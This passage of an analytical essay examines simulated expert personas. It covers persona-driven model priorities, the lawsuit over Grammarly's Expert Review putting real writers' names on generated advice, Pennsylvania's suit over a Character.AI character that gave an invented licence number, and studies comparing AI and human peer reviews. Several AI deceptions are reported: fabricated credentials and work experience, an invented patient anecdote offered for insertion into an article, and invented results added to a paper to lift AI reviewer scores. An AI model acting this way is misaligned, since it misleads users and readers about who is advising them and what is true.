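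With GPT-5.6-Sol, 99.5% of the simulated pharmacists chose the medication and all the simulated molecular specialists chose the genetic evidence. Most simulated coordinators and investigators chose a complete check of the eligibility rules. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each had the same most common answer as GPT-5.6-Sol within every group. When the researchers removed the personas from GPT-5.6-Sol's prompts, a complete check became the most common choice in all four groups, at 58 to 63%.

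Zhu and colleagues summarise the change with Cramér's V, which measures how closely two sets of categories go together:

V = √( χ² / (n × (k − 1)) )

χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if profession and priority were unrelated, n is the number of answers, 800, and k is the smaller of the number of professions and the number of options, which is 3. V is 0 when profession and priority are unrelated and 1 when every member of a profession gives the same answer and all three options occur. V fell from .928 with personas to .063 without them.

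V dropped without personas because the four "professions" then existed only in the researchers' records, and the model could not tell them apart. Random variation in 800 answers gives a V of about .06, so .063 means no association. The high value with personas arose because the study assigned each profession its responsibilities and the aspects it should review. The experiment therefore shows that models follow an assigned focus very closely. Without answers from real pharmacists or investigators to compare with, it cannot show that real professionals have these priorities.

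For feedback, giving the model a focus may be enough. A user who asks once without a role will probably get comments on the eligibility rules in general, while one who also asks the model to respond as a pharmacist will get comments on the drug. In another of the studies by Zhu and colleagues, 1,000 simulated scientists from four fields chose different research questions to pursue next, although they did equally well on a check of their understanding of the evidence. This fits the idea that a role changes what the model focuses on without making it more knowledgeable.

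The user could also get the same focus without mentioning a pharmacist, by asking the model to check the patient's medication against the trial's exclusion rules. This request leaves out irrelevant biography that could affect the model's answer. None of these studies compared a role with a plain checklist of the same content, which would be the fairest test. But the user has to know what to put on a checklist, so roles are most useful to people who know that pharmacists review trials but not what pharmacists look for.

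### When experts are the wrong target

The argument against making a model resemble experts depends on cases in which the model judges better than experts do. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) report one in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing research ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting past a chatbot's safety training, and asked which idea had done better in experiments. Their system combined a search tool for earlier papers with a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs.

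The researchers also recruited 25 experts in language processing, five per topic, to judge 45 pairs. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgement.

| Who predicted the better idea | Correct, of 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% |
| The best expert on each topic | 60.0% |
| The fine-tuned system | 64.4% |

A simulated panel that matched these experts perfectly would have been right 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. It would also have copied their tendency to favor mathematically complex ideas that turned out not to work. The system avoided this because it learned from experimental results rather than expert opinion.

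The margin is small in absolute terms. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right, compared with 22 for the majority and 27 for the best experts. But Wen and colleagues picked those best experts after seeing the answers, so a user could not have known in advance whom to ask. The system also reached 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, so its success on the 45 pairs is unlikely to be luck.

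This is weaker support for asking a chatbot without a role than it first appears, because models without the special training, including GPT-4.1 itself and o3, did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool. A researcher who asked an ordinary chatbot in 2025 would have gained nothing over the experts. Models have improved a great deal since, but a user still needs evidence that a model is good at the particular judgement before preferring it to people who do the work.

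Predicting which idea will do better is also only a small part of feedback. The system gives a verdict without reasons, and when Wen and colleagues trained versions to reason before answering, accuracy fell to 48%. An author who learns that a rival idea will probably do better may save months of work, but she still does not know what is wrong with her own idea or how to fix it.

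## The case against borrowed names and credentials

People who object to borrowed names and credentials may be making any of three complaints: the imitated person never agreed, the product misleads users about who stands behind the advice, or a chatbot is practising a profession that legally requires a licence. Each can be true without the others. A writer who privately asks a chatbot to edit like a favourite columnist doesn't have the columnist's permission, but knows the columnist isn't involved. A columnist might let a service use her name while its subscribers wrongly believe she reads their drafts. An invented doctor doesn't use a real person's name, but can still claim to have a licence.

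In the United States in 2026, the journalist Julia Angwin sued the owner of the writing assistant Grammarly for using people's names without their consent, and Pennsylvania sued the chatbot company Character Technologies over a character with a made-up licence.

### Grammarly's Expert Review

Grammarly, which began as a grammar checker, says it has 40 million daily users. In August 2025 it added a tool called Expert Review to its $12-a-month plan. The company renamed itself Superhuman that October and kept Grammarly as a product.

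Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes what a subscriber saw. The tool first displayed the message "finding experts to review your piece", then "Applying ideas from" a particular person, such as Angwin, with a short summary of her career. Comments under her name appeared beside passages of the draft, for example "Sharpen the opening" or "Frame legal stakes succinctly". Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, described as "inspired" by her, and another click inserted sample text into the draft.

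The experts included the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the technology journalist Kara Swisher. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026) adds the psychologist Steven Pinker and a number of lesser-known academics. Some of the experts, such as the astronomer Carl Sagan and the feminist author bell hooks, were already dead. The historian David Abulafia, who was also on the list, died on 24 January 2026, according to eWeek's *Grammarly's AI Expert Review Sparks Backlash Over Consent* (2026). He was alive for the tool's first five months, so Grammarly could have asked him.

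Users could not choose a reviewer. Shishir Mehrotra, Superhuman's chief executive, later said that the names "came right from the popular LLMs", according to *Sloppelgängers*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age. He compared the tool to asking a chatbot who would be most useful to comment on a text and then having it draw on those people's work. Karpathy recommended a similar method in December 2025, but Grammarly chose the question and charged for the answer. Taking the names from LLMs may explain why some of the experts had outdated job titles, since a model's information is only as recent as its training text.

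Grammarly was drawing more web traffic than Copilot or Claude in October 2025, according to Barker's *Grammarly Revisited* (2025), but its new tool attracted little attention at first. *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, dates the first critical report, in Wired, to 4 March 2026. Two days later, The Verge reported that the experts included its own editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel, and many other technology journalists.

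One of them was Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer. *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* reports that Superhuman told him experts could opt out by email. This left the work to the people whose names the company had used, who had no reliable way to find out that it had used them. Newton could not get the tool to show his own name. Kaitlyn Tiffany of The Atlantic, whose name The Verge had also found in the tool, pasted in many of her own articles and some that a chatbot had made up, but Grammarly always showed other writers instead.

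On 11 March Superhuman announced that it was disabling Expert Review. Angwin filed her lawsuit later that day in federal court in the Southern District of New York. Mehrotra apologized but called the legal claims "without merit". beSpacific's *Grammarly says it will stop using AI to clone experts without permission* quotes a statement admitting that the company had "clearly missed the mark".

### What Angwin has to prove

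The lawsuit makes four claims and relies mainly on the right of publicity. Schneider explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that copyright claims depend on whether a company copied someone's creative work, while right-of-publicity claims depend on whether it used someone's identity commercially without consent. Angwin therefore doesn't need to show that any model copied her articles.

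| Claim | What it covers |
|---|---|
| California common law | Using a person's identity to the user's own advantage, without consent, and causing injury |
| California Civil Code, section 3344 | Knowingly using a name on or in products, or to advertise or sell them, without prior consent |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Using a living person's name for advertising or trade without written consent |
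| Unjust enrichment, as an alternative to the others | Keeping money gained unfairly at someone else's expense |

None of these claims requires proof that a user was fooled. The complaint does allege that Superhuman designed the tool to make customers believe the experts were taking part, or were at least associated with the comments. But the claims belong to the people whose names appeared, and no subscriber is suing, so Angwin could win without the court deciding whether Expert Review misled anyone who paid for it.

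Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the tool used without consent, a group she estimates at hundreds of people or more. She asks for damages, an order against further violations and the return of what Superhuman earned, which the complaint puts in the millions of dollars. Mehrotra has said that the tool got very little use. That could reduce the money at stake but would not show that anyone had consented.

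The word "knowingly" in the California statute may matter more. If a language model picked the names separately for each draft, Superhuman could argue that no employee decided to use Angwin's. Angwin could answer that the company built a product to display real people's names and knew it had asked none of them for permission. Her answer seems stronger, at least for the period after the press reports. Under the New York statute, a plaintiff can win without proving knowledge, though a jury can award extra damages if the company knew.

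The statute also protects only living people, and the complaint includes no separate claim on behalf of the dead. So the case may settle very little for the families of hooks or Abulafia.

Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John G. Koeltl as the judge. No ruling on the claims appears to have been reported yet.

Even a clear victory would leave people in other states with different rights. Angwin wrote in The New York Times that at least 25 states have publicity laws similar to New York's. Quoted in FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026), she complains that some state laws apply only to advertising and some protect only celebrities. A law that protects only celebrities would cover Stephen King but probably not the average professor, whose comments a student is more likely to want.

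Angwin wants a federal right of publicity. She thinks the No Fakes Act, a US Senate bill that would ban unauthorized digital replicas of people, is too narrow. The bill deals with imitations of a person's voice or appearance, whereas Expert Review used a name and written advice.

### Attribution and invention

Superhuman defended itself by saying it had given credit to influential people. Alex Gay, one of its vice presidents, said the experts appeared because their published works were publicly available and widely cited, and that the tool did not claim their endorsement or direct participation. A disclaimer, which Newton found a few hundred words down a support page, said that references to experts were "for informational purposes only" and did not indicate any affiliation.

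In *CEO Confronted Over Using AI to Clone Real People Without Their Consent*, Wilkins reports an interview with Patel in which Mehrotra developed the argument. Mehrotra said that people who use someone's work should credit them, and that "to attribute you, you have to use your name". He considered impersonation a different matter, and thought it "quite a big stretch" to apply the word to Expert Review. But as Patel pointed out, Angwin's claims are about the commercial use of names, so a company could lose without having impersonated anyone.

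Parts of the tool did resemble attribution. When Newton submitted a colleague's report on a protest at OpenAI, the tool produced a comment under the name of John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. The comment recommended opening with sensory imagery, and the explanation added that Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood* draws readers in with vivid detail. A reader can check that claim against the book, and a critic could make it without asking anyone. But Carreyrou had never seen the report, so putting his name on advice about its opening credits him with a judgement he did not make.

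Patel made the same objection to advice under his own name, which recommended "adding emotional or stakes-based words" to headlines. He told Mehrotra, "You just made something up and put my name on it," and said he had never given anyone such advice in over 15 years as an editor.

A tool could describe an author's published work without attributing its feedback to the author. One commenter on Language Log thought it should be legal to sell a service that edits drafts by the rules in Strunk and White's writing manual, and to name the manual in describing the service. Similarly, an unsigned comment on a draft might mention that *Bad Blood* opens its scenes with physical detail and link to an example. The tool would lose some of its appeal, because the user would no longer seem to be getting an edit from Carreyrou.

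Mehrotra's comparison with ordinary chatbots is harder to dismiss. Anyone can paste a draft into a chatbot and have it edit as Newton would, without Newton's permission and, he notes, without even a disclaimer. Newton still considers Expert Review worse, because Superhuman turned an ability that every model has into a product feature and charged for it, but he finds the distinction "narrower than I'd like it to be". Chatbot companies also charge subscriptions, so the main difference is that their users think of the name themselves, while Grammarly supplied names to people who had only asked for feedback.

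Gwern's virtual comments also differ from Expert Review because the author would know from the start that the critic was a simulation, and the scheme did not depend on selling the critics' names. An imitated forum member could still object to the comments.

### Bad edits under trusted names

Angwin objected to the quality of the edits as well as to the use of her name. One suggestion was to replace the factual opening of an investigative article with a story about an invented patient called Laura whose medical privacy had been violated. According to *Sloppelgängers*, the tool wrote the whole anecdote and offered a button to paste it into the article. Angwin called this "a deception that could end my career as a journalist".

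A user who followed the suggestion would publish a confabulation. An invented patient in a news story misleads every reader, whereas a simulated critic who claims to have tried a method a hundred times misleads only the author, provided the author keeps the claim out of the text. Even the milder advice under Carreyrou's name, to start with "a chant echoing off glass towers or chalk dust in the air", carries some of this risk, because a reporter who had not observed such a detail would be making it up.

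Most of the comments were bland. Newton found that the ones under Swisher's name had none of her bluntness and suggested a digression of doubtful value. The author Benjamin Dreyer submitted lorem ipsum, a meaningless placeholder text, and still received writing tips under Stephen King's name. These are anecdotes from people with reason to be annoyed, and no one systematically compared the comments with edits by the people named. The King example doesn't need that comparison, because no editor could give useful advice on meaningless text.

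Bad advice given under a real person's name can also hurt that person. The complaint describes a hypothetical user who follows "Angwin's" suggestions, gets a poor grade or a negative performance review, and blames her. It gives no example of this happening, and the tool's low usage makes many such cases less likely. Still, Angwin could not correct the advice, because she would never see it.

In the interview, Mehrotra mostly treated the affair as a failure of quality. He called Expert Review "off-strategy" and said it was not good for experts or users. *Sloppelgängers* criticises him for never conceding that the company should have asked first. Better edits would have helped subscribers, but they would also have made the imitation more convincing and the missing consent more serious. A simulated Angwin that edited as well as the real one could compete with her for work.

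### Who users think is answering

Nobody seems to have asked users of Expert Review what they believed, so it is unclear whether it misled them. The design gives reasons for concern. It used the phrase "finding experts" and put the experts' names next to passages in the draft. Patel said the names also had small check marks beside them, which made them look official. But the longer suggestions used the word "inspired", which another commenter on Language Log described as a conventional sign that a person has not authorized something. The commenter conceded that the general public may not always understand it that way.

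John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that the names were a design choice meant to make the feedback "feel more credible and domain-specific". By that account, the tool relied on false authority, the credibility that advice gains from a name, title or licence with no real connection to it. Grammarly could have left the names out if they did not make users value the comments more. This argument rests on the product's design, and whether people defer to simulated experts needs to be tested by experiment.

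Students may be the users most at risk. Several universities subscribe to Grammarly and direct students to it, and the company lists Stanford, Boston University and the University of Pennsylvania as clients. A student may find it hard to reject a comment that carries the name of a leading scholar in her field, particularly when accepting it takes one click. Professional editors such as Newton and Patel, who had little need for the advice, could tell at once that it was poor.

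Users who write their own personas are in a better position because they know the professor in the sidebar is a prompt. Knowing this doesn't remove the effect completely, since one of the Impressona writers still felt pressured.

### Invented licences

A licence, unlike a reputation, comes from a public authority. A licensing board checks a doctor's training before she can practise, and can discipline her or withdraw the licence if she harms patients. Patients can confirm this using the licence number. A chatbot that gives an invented number offers the same reassurance, though no board has checked it or can discipline it.

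In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters. One character, Emilie, gave an investigator an invented licence number. The state argues that this amounts to practising a licensed profession without a licence. The company replied that it labels its characters as fiction.

A model can invent a licence number without planning to deceive. Doctors usually give their licence number when asked, so a number is the likely continuation for a model playing a doctor. The work experience that Qwen invented in research by Lu and colleagues is a similar case.

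The company's label resembles Grammarly's disclaimer but is a better defence in one respect, since most visitors to Character.AI presumably know that they are talking to invented characters. But a character's specific answer can contradict the general label. A user who doubts the character and asks for its licence number is trying to find out whether the label applies to the advice, and an invented number leads her to believe that it does not. A character that stepped out of its role at that point would protect her better than a notice on the page. This would do little harm to the fiction, since a story about a psychiatrist rarely depends on a valid licence number.

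A California law, AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, applies existing bans on falsely implying a health-care licence to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system. The ban covers the system's "functionality" as well as its advertising, so a company can break the law through what its chatbot tells a patient. The law also forbids terms implying that a licensed human is providing the advice. Licensing boards can enforce it, and each prohibited use counts as a separate violation.

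Under such a law, much depends on what the chatbot's words imply. A chatbot that describes itself as "your licensed therapist" is an easy case. The question is harder when a patient tells a general-purpose chatbot to answer as a radiologist, because she supplied the title herself and knows that no radiologist is present. If the answer only uses a radiologist's vocabulary, the developer does not seem to have made a false claim. An answer that begins "In my twenty years of reading scans" does make a false claim, even though she asked for the role, but she has less reason to believe it.

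Removing the title would not settle whether the chatbot should give the advice at all. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling. The ban prevents more harm than California's rule if the advice is bad, but it also deprives patients of more help if the advice is good and they have no one else to ask. California's rule is easier to reconcile with the case for simulated feedback, since patients lose nothing useful when a chatbot stops inventing credentials.

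### What consent repairs

beSpacific reports that after withdrawing Expert Review, Mehrotra said he hoped to let experts decide whether to take part, how the product presents their knowledge and how they make money from it. Superhuman is planning a store where experts can offer AI agents based on themselves and keep 70% of the revenue. Patel objected that he would have to build and advertise an imitation of himself because AI companies had already taken his life's work without paying for it.

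An expert who joins the store consents to the use of her name from then on, but not to the earlier training of the models on her writing, which would continue to shape their answers whether she joined or not. Newton regards this less visible use as the bigger problem, and complains that Grammarly "just had the bad manners to put my name on it".

Consent fully answers Angwin's main legal complaint, and it gives the expert some power over quality, because she can refuse to take part unless she approves of the results. How much her consent helps users depends on what she contributes. Kaag contributed a lot to his own chatbot. He spent 30 hours recording his thoughts on Thoreau's *Walden* for the company Rebind, which quotes the recordings word for word when readers ask about the book. Readers who see a comment under Kaag's name can be confident that he said it.

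This works for *Walden* because readers have long asked similar questions about it, and Kaag could prepare for them. It would not work for an unpublished draft, because an expert cannot record comments on a text she has never seen. Any tool that reviews new drafts therefore has to generate its comments. Even if the expert has signed a contract, she did not write the comments that appear under her name.

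GPTZero, a company known for software that detects AI-written text, sells a service of this kind, presenting its feedback as trained by named reviewers. Superhuman agreed to buy the company in June 2026. "Trained by" could mean that a reviewer corrected thousands of comments, supplied a few old reviews or approved a description of her style. These would give users very different reasons to trust the feedback. Unless GPTZero explains what the reviewer did and compares the comments with the reviewer's own, the name is mainly evidence that the reviewer agreed to its use.

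An expert's consent may make false authority more persuasive. A user who learned that Stephen King had nothing to do with Expert Review could discount its advice. If King had agreed to take part, the user would have good reason to trust the advice more, though the model might still give writing tips on lorem ipsum placeholder text. A fair label would say what the expert did, such as choosing the criteria or checking a sample of the comments, and that they have not read the user's draft.

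Agreements can also outlast the situation in which people made them. The ethnographic study *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, whose participants doubted that a model could replace them, also found that professionals worried about how others would reuse their expertise. The sale of GPTZero illustrates why they might worry. A reviewer who was happy to work with a small company could find that her contribution now belongs to the makers of Expert Review, and whether she can withdraw it depends on her contract. Removing what a model has learned from her corrections is much harder than withdrawing her name, so she would do well to settle the permitted uses before she starts.

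An expert's consent changes very little in licensed professions. A psychiatrist can let a chatbot use her name and even her old case notes, subject to her patients' privacy, but she can't transfer her licence to it. She could read each answer and take responsibility for it under her licence before the patient sees it, but the patient would then be relying on a real psychiatrist with limited time, which is the problem the simulation was meant to solve.

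## Do simulated reviewers raise what real peer reviewers raise?

Even if an expert lets a simulation use her name, its comments may be nothing like those of real experts. Peer review is the best place to compare simulated and real comments, because several experts comment on the same paper and some journals and conferences publish their reviews.

### Counting shared comments

Most comparisons use an overlap rate, the share of comments in one review that also appear, in substance, in another review of the same work. If A is the set of comments in one review and B the set in the other, then

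overlap rate = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Suppose a simulated reviewer makes eight criticisms of a draft and a human referee, Anna, makes six. Both make two of the same criticisms: the sample is too small, and the author has not compared the method with an older one. The overlap is 25% of the simulated reviewer's comments (2/8) but 33% of Anna's (2/6), so the percentage depends on whose comments are in the denominator.

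The right comparison for the simulation's 25% overlap with Anna is the overlap between two human reviewers of the same paper. Suppose a second human referee, Ben, makes ten criticisms, and two of his first eight match Anna's. Over the same number of comments, his overlap with her is also 25%, so the simulation resembles Anna as much as a real colleague does. Editors ask several referees because each notices different things, so complete overlap would be a strange goal.

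Pooling the reviewers changes the result. If the simulation also shares two other criticisms with Ben, half of its comments match those of at least one human, though the simulation is no better than before.

Researchers usually count only criticisms, and counting praise too can inflate the number of matches. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), for example, one broad compliment from Llama-4-Scout-17B matched six separate strengths that human reviewers had listed.

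An overlap rate measures how often simulated and human reviewers raise the same points, not whether those points are correct. *PRISM* (2026) describes a conference paper in which four human reviewers together found 14 valid flaws and an AI reviewer also found 14, with almost no overlap. Half of the human reviewers' points concerned experimental design, while the AI reviewer commented more on the limits of where the method applies. This is only one paper, but its author would have been wrong to dismiss the AI review because it didn't match the human ones.

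### GPT-4 against journal and conference reviewers

The first large comparison used GPT-4, so its results are now dated. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 3,096 papers from 15 Nature-family journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They chose papers from 2022 and 2023 because GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. The model could process only 8,192 tokens at once, so it received the first 6,500 tokens of each paper and no images. This was enough for the average ICLR paper but covered only about half of the average Nature-family paper.

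GPT-4 also counted the matches between reviews. It reduced each review, human or simulated, to a list of criticisms, then compared two lists at a time, pairing criticisms that made the same point and rating how similar they were. Its matching was too lenient, so the researchers kept only pairs it rated at least 7 out of 10. When they judged 12,035 pairs of comments themselves, they agreed with 78% of the matches GPT-4 had found, and GPT-4 had found 88% of the matches they identified. Some of the counted matches are therefore wrong, but such errors also affect comparisons between two human reviewers.

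| Overlap rate | Nature-family journals | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with one human reviewer | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| One human reviewer with another | 28.58% | 35.25% |
| GPT-4's comments on a different paper with one human reviewer | 0.43% | 3.91% |

GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as a second human's did. The last row is a control for vague advice, such as "add more experiments", which could match a review of almost any paper. Liang and colleagues shuffled the feedback, comparing each human review with GPT-4's comments on another paper from the same journal and broad field, or from the same year of ICLR. The overlap almost disappeared, so the original matches came from comments about the particular paper.

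GPT-4 does less well when measured by the share of human reviewers' points that it also raised. In the Nature-family journals, it raised 11% of the points made by a single reviewer, 21% of those made by two and 32% of those made by three or more. It was therefore better at finding points that reviewers shared, but it still missed about two thirds of those made by at least three.

The overlap was highest for weak papers. At ICLR, GPT-4 matched a human reviewer 47% of the time on rejected papers and 31% on the best accepted ones. Two human reviewers matched each other in the same pattern, at 44% and 24%, probably because weak papers have more obvious faults.

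Similar overlap rates can also hide different priorities, as *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) points out in a review of this research. In a sample of the ICLR papers, GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research about seven times as often as people did, but on its novelty only about a tenth as often. Both suggested more experiments, but of different kinds. GPT-4 was twice as likely to suggest more datasets, while people were almost seven times as likely to suggest ablations, which remove one part of a method to see what it contributes. Suggesting an ablation requires more understanding of how the method works than suggesting another dataset, which could apply to almost any paper.

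Reviews by later models also seem to emphasize different weaknesses than human reviews do. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) sorted the weaknesses named by three models and by human reviewers into 14 themes. Weak comparisons with existing methods came up more often in the models' reviews, while missing analysis of computing costs came up more often in the human reviews.

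Liang and colleagues also asked 308 researchers at 110 American institutions to judge GPT-4's feedback on their own papers. About 57% found it helpful or very helpful. Compared with human feedback, 20% found it more helpful, 20% about as helpful, and 42% less helpful than many reviewers but more helpful than some. About two thirds thought it raised at least some points that people had overlooked. Others complained that it was vague and lacked in-depth criticism of their models' design. The participants had volunteered to try an AI tool, so they were probably better disposed towards it than most authors. Even so, the results support the case for simulation when the alternative is no feedback, because the feedback arrives within minutes and is better than a poor reviewer's.

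### Ten personas for one draft

*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* is closer to how a student would use simulated reviewers today, getting comments from several of them before submitting a paper. Di Wu, who built the tool, tested it on 20 of Wu's own submissions to the four main computer architecture conferences, because the confidential reviews of other people's papers were not available.

A language model wrote the tool's 200 personas by combining 10 subfields with 20 reviewing styles. The software converts each draft's title, abstract and first 4,000 characters into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It does the same for each persona's description and picks the ten personas whose embeddings are closest to the draft's, without using any reviewing style twice. Each persona then writes five to ten comments without seeing the others' comments.

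Wu sorted the human reviewers' concerns by severity and gave major ones a weight of 3, moderate ones 2 and minor ones 1. The main score is the share of this weight that the simulated reviewers anticipated:

severity-weighted recall = (weight of anticipated concerns) / (weight of all human concerns)

If a paper has one major and one minor concern and the personas raise only the major one, the score is 3/4, while an unweighted count would give 1/2.

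In May 2026, the ten personas, running on Claude Opus 4.7, anticipated 85% of the human reviewers' concerns on the average paper, or 88% when the concerns are weighted. Across all the papers, they raised 139 of the 145 major concerns, 86% of the moderate ones and 41% of the minor ones.

These figures look far better than GPT-4's, but the method explains some of the difference. The ten personas together made 94 comments per paper, and with that many comments, some matches are easy. With four personas, the share of anticipated concerns fell from 85% to 72%. About half of the matches the study counted were partial, meaning the simulated comment only took "a related angle" on the human one. Opus 4.7 both wrote the comments and decided which ones matched. The study didn't compare human reviewers with each other, so we don't know what share of Anna's concerns ten more humans would have anticipated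 under the same rules.

The choice of papers is another limit. Wu's 20 submissions came from only 12 projects, because some were revisions of earlier ones, and all reflect one author's habits and weaknesses. Wu no longer had access to the original reviews of one paper and reconstructed them from the reply to the referees. Outsiders cannot check the matches because the papers and reviews are confidential. A developer who also supplies the test cases can unintentionally favour the tool in many ways, though the fixed set of personas and the published software reduce this risk.

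About 29 comments per paper matched no human concern. Some were probably valid points that the referees had not written down, but the author has to read them all to find out which. The software groups similar comments and ranks each group by how many personas raised it and how severe they considered it. The first ten groups contained 56% of the human concerns the software had found, compared with 28% when the groups were in random order.

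The study did not test a model without personas, so it cannot show that they helped. Their expertise seems to have mattered little, since how closely the personas matched a paper's topic had no relation to how many of the human reviewers' concerns they anticipated (a correlation of −0.07). This agrees with the evidence that expert roles add little knowledge. Wu's software attributed 83% of the missed concerns to an angle that none of the ten personas covered. Assigning the personas more varied angles might therefore help more than giving them better credentials.

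### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in real peer review, at AAAI-26, a major AI conference whose reviewing ran from August to November 2025. The organisers produced one AI review for each of the 22,977 papers in full review, in less than a day and at a cost of under a dollar per paper. Each review was clearly labelled as AI-generated, gave no score and came in addition to the human reviews.

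The system used GPT-5, which was OpenAI's most capable available model at the time. Five separate prompts covered the paper's central argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. GPT-5 could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised the draft.

The prompts that Biswas and colleagues describe assigned tasks, such as verifying the equations, and none used a persona. The organisers kept the exact wording secret to stop authors from exploiting it, so the prompts may have included a phrase such as "you are a reviewer", but the design did not depend on it. The trial is therefore better evidence for giving a model a checklist than for having it play an expert.

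To test the design, the organisers planted 783 errors in copies of 120 published papers. GPT-5 found 43% of them when given a single prompt asking for a review, while the full system found 64%. The gain was largest for flaws in the central argument, from 35% to 67%. The full system also used more computation and extra tools, so the separate questions may not explain all of the improvement.

Authors and committee members then completed a survey, giving 5,834 ratings of individual reviews from −2 to 2. On average, AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria.

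| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggestions for the presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggestions for the research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

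About 71% of the ratings of AI reviews came from committee members, but 65% of the ratings of human reviews came from authors, who may judge any review of their own paper more harshly. This could exaggerate the differences between the average ratings of AI and human reviews. Raters also knew which reviews were AI-generated and chose whether to respond.

Of the committee members surveyed, 49.4% agreed that the AI review overlooked points a human would likely have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. The survey had no equivalent question about human reviews, but human reviewers overlap so little that they would often have missed points another human would have caught. 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 21.3% disagreed.

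In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty, significance and impact poorly. Another was that they dwelt on minor problems. A long list of small errors is more useful to an author than to a committee deciding whether the work matters. Only 13.8% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper.

### When the reviewers are too alike

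One AI review alongside several human ones adds another view. A student whose reviewers are all simulated may get less variety than the number of reviews suggests. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a paper from May, tested this by converting reviews into embeddings and measuring how close they were. The measure, cosine similarity, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they differ. For m reviews of one paper, they averaged it over all pairs:

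similarity = 2 / (m(m − 1)) × Σ sim(rᵢ, rⱼ), for i < j

The researchers gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a random sample of 60 ICLR 2026 papers and told them to act as "the best reviewer in the world". They compared the models' reviews with the conference's own. They also compared reviews across all 19,490 papers submitted that year, using a detector that estimated AI had written 21% of the reviews entirely.

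| Reviews compared | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, whole review | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |
| Different papers, all reviews submitted to ICLR | 0.467 | 0.486 |

In the last row, "human" includes reviews that people wrote with AI help. The difference there is small, perhaps because reviewers used many models and prompts. In the controlled test, both models had the same prompt, which accounts for some of the similarity. But the gap on the same paper grew when the researchers removed the summaries and praise, so standard opening paragraphs did not cause it.

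The simulated reviews of different papers were alike partly because they reused stock phrases. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in 22% of Claude's reviews, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. This is consistent with the shuffling test, in which GPT-4's comments hardly ever matched a human review of another paper, because that test counted only points that a human had also made. A model's review can contain both specific points that humans also raise and questions that suit any paper.

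The scores show more directly why a panel of simulated reviewers may amount to one opinion. Across the 60 papers, GPT-5.1's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with Claude's, while human reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.14 with one another. If every pair in a group of n reviewers has the correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent opinions that would be worth as much:

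n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten reviewers whose scores have a correlation of 0.49 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and ten with a correlation of 0.14 are worth about 4.4. This is a rough guide because some agreement reflects the real quality of the papers. But the models' scores had a correlation of just 0.15 with the humans' scores, so much of the models' agreement was about things the humans did not see or did not care about. Ten personas on a single model would probably agree even more than GPT-5.1 and Claude, which come from different companies.

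Baumann and colleagues argue that when human reviewers make different mistakes, some of those mistakes cancel out. If simulated reviewers share a mistake, adding more of them makes a paper's author more confident in it.

Similar preferences also make simulated reviewers' scores easy to raise. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite each of the 60 papers in response to an AI review, without doing any new research. AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most changes were to style, but the model added a section of invented results to one paper. A writer who revises a draft until the simulated reviewer approves, as some Impressona users did after each change, may therefore be adapting to its preferences without improving the work.

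Embeddings reflect wording as well as substance, so two reviews can have similar embeddings while criticising different things. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) avoids this by measuring the overlap between the criticisms themselves. Between ICLR 2026 and ICLR 2027, the overlap between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% to 21.3%. Within a paper, two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-generated overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. That difference is about half of the rise, so flagged reviews cannot account for all of it. Reviewers may also have used AI in ways the detector missed.

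Overlap rates can be compared only within the same study. The 12% is far below the 35% that Liang and colleagues found between human reviewers at the same conference, probably because the two studies match comments differently.

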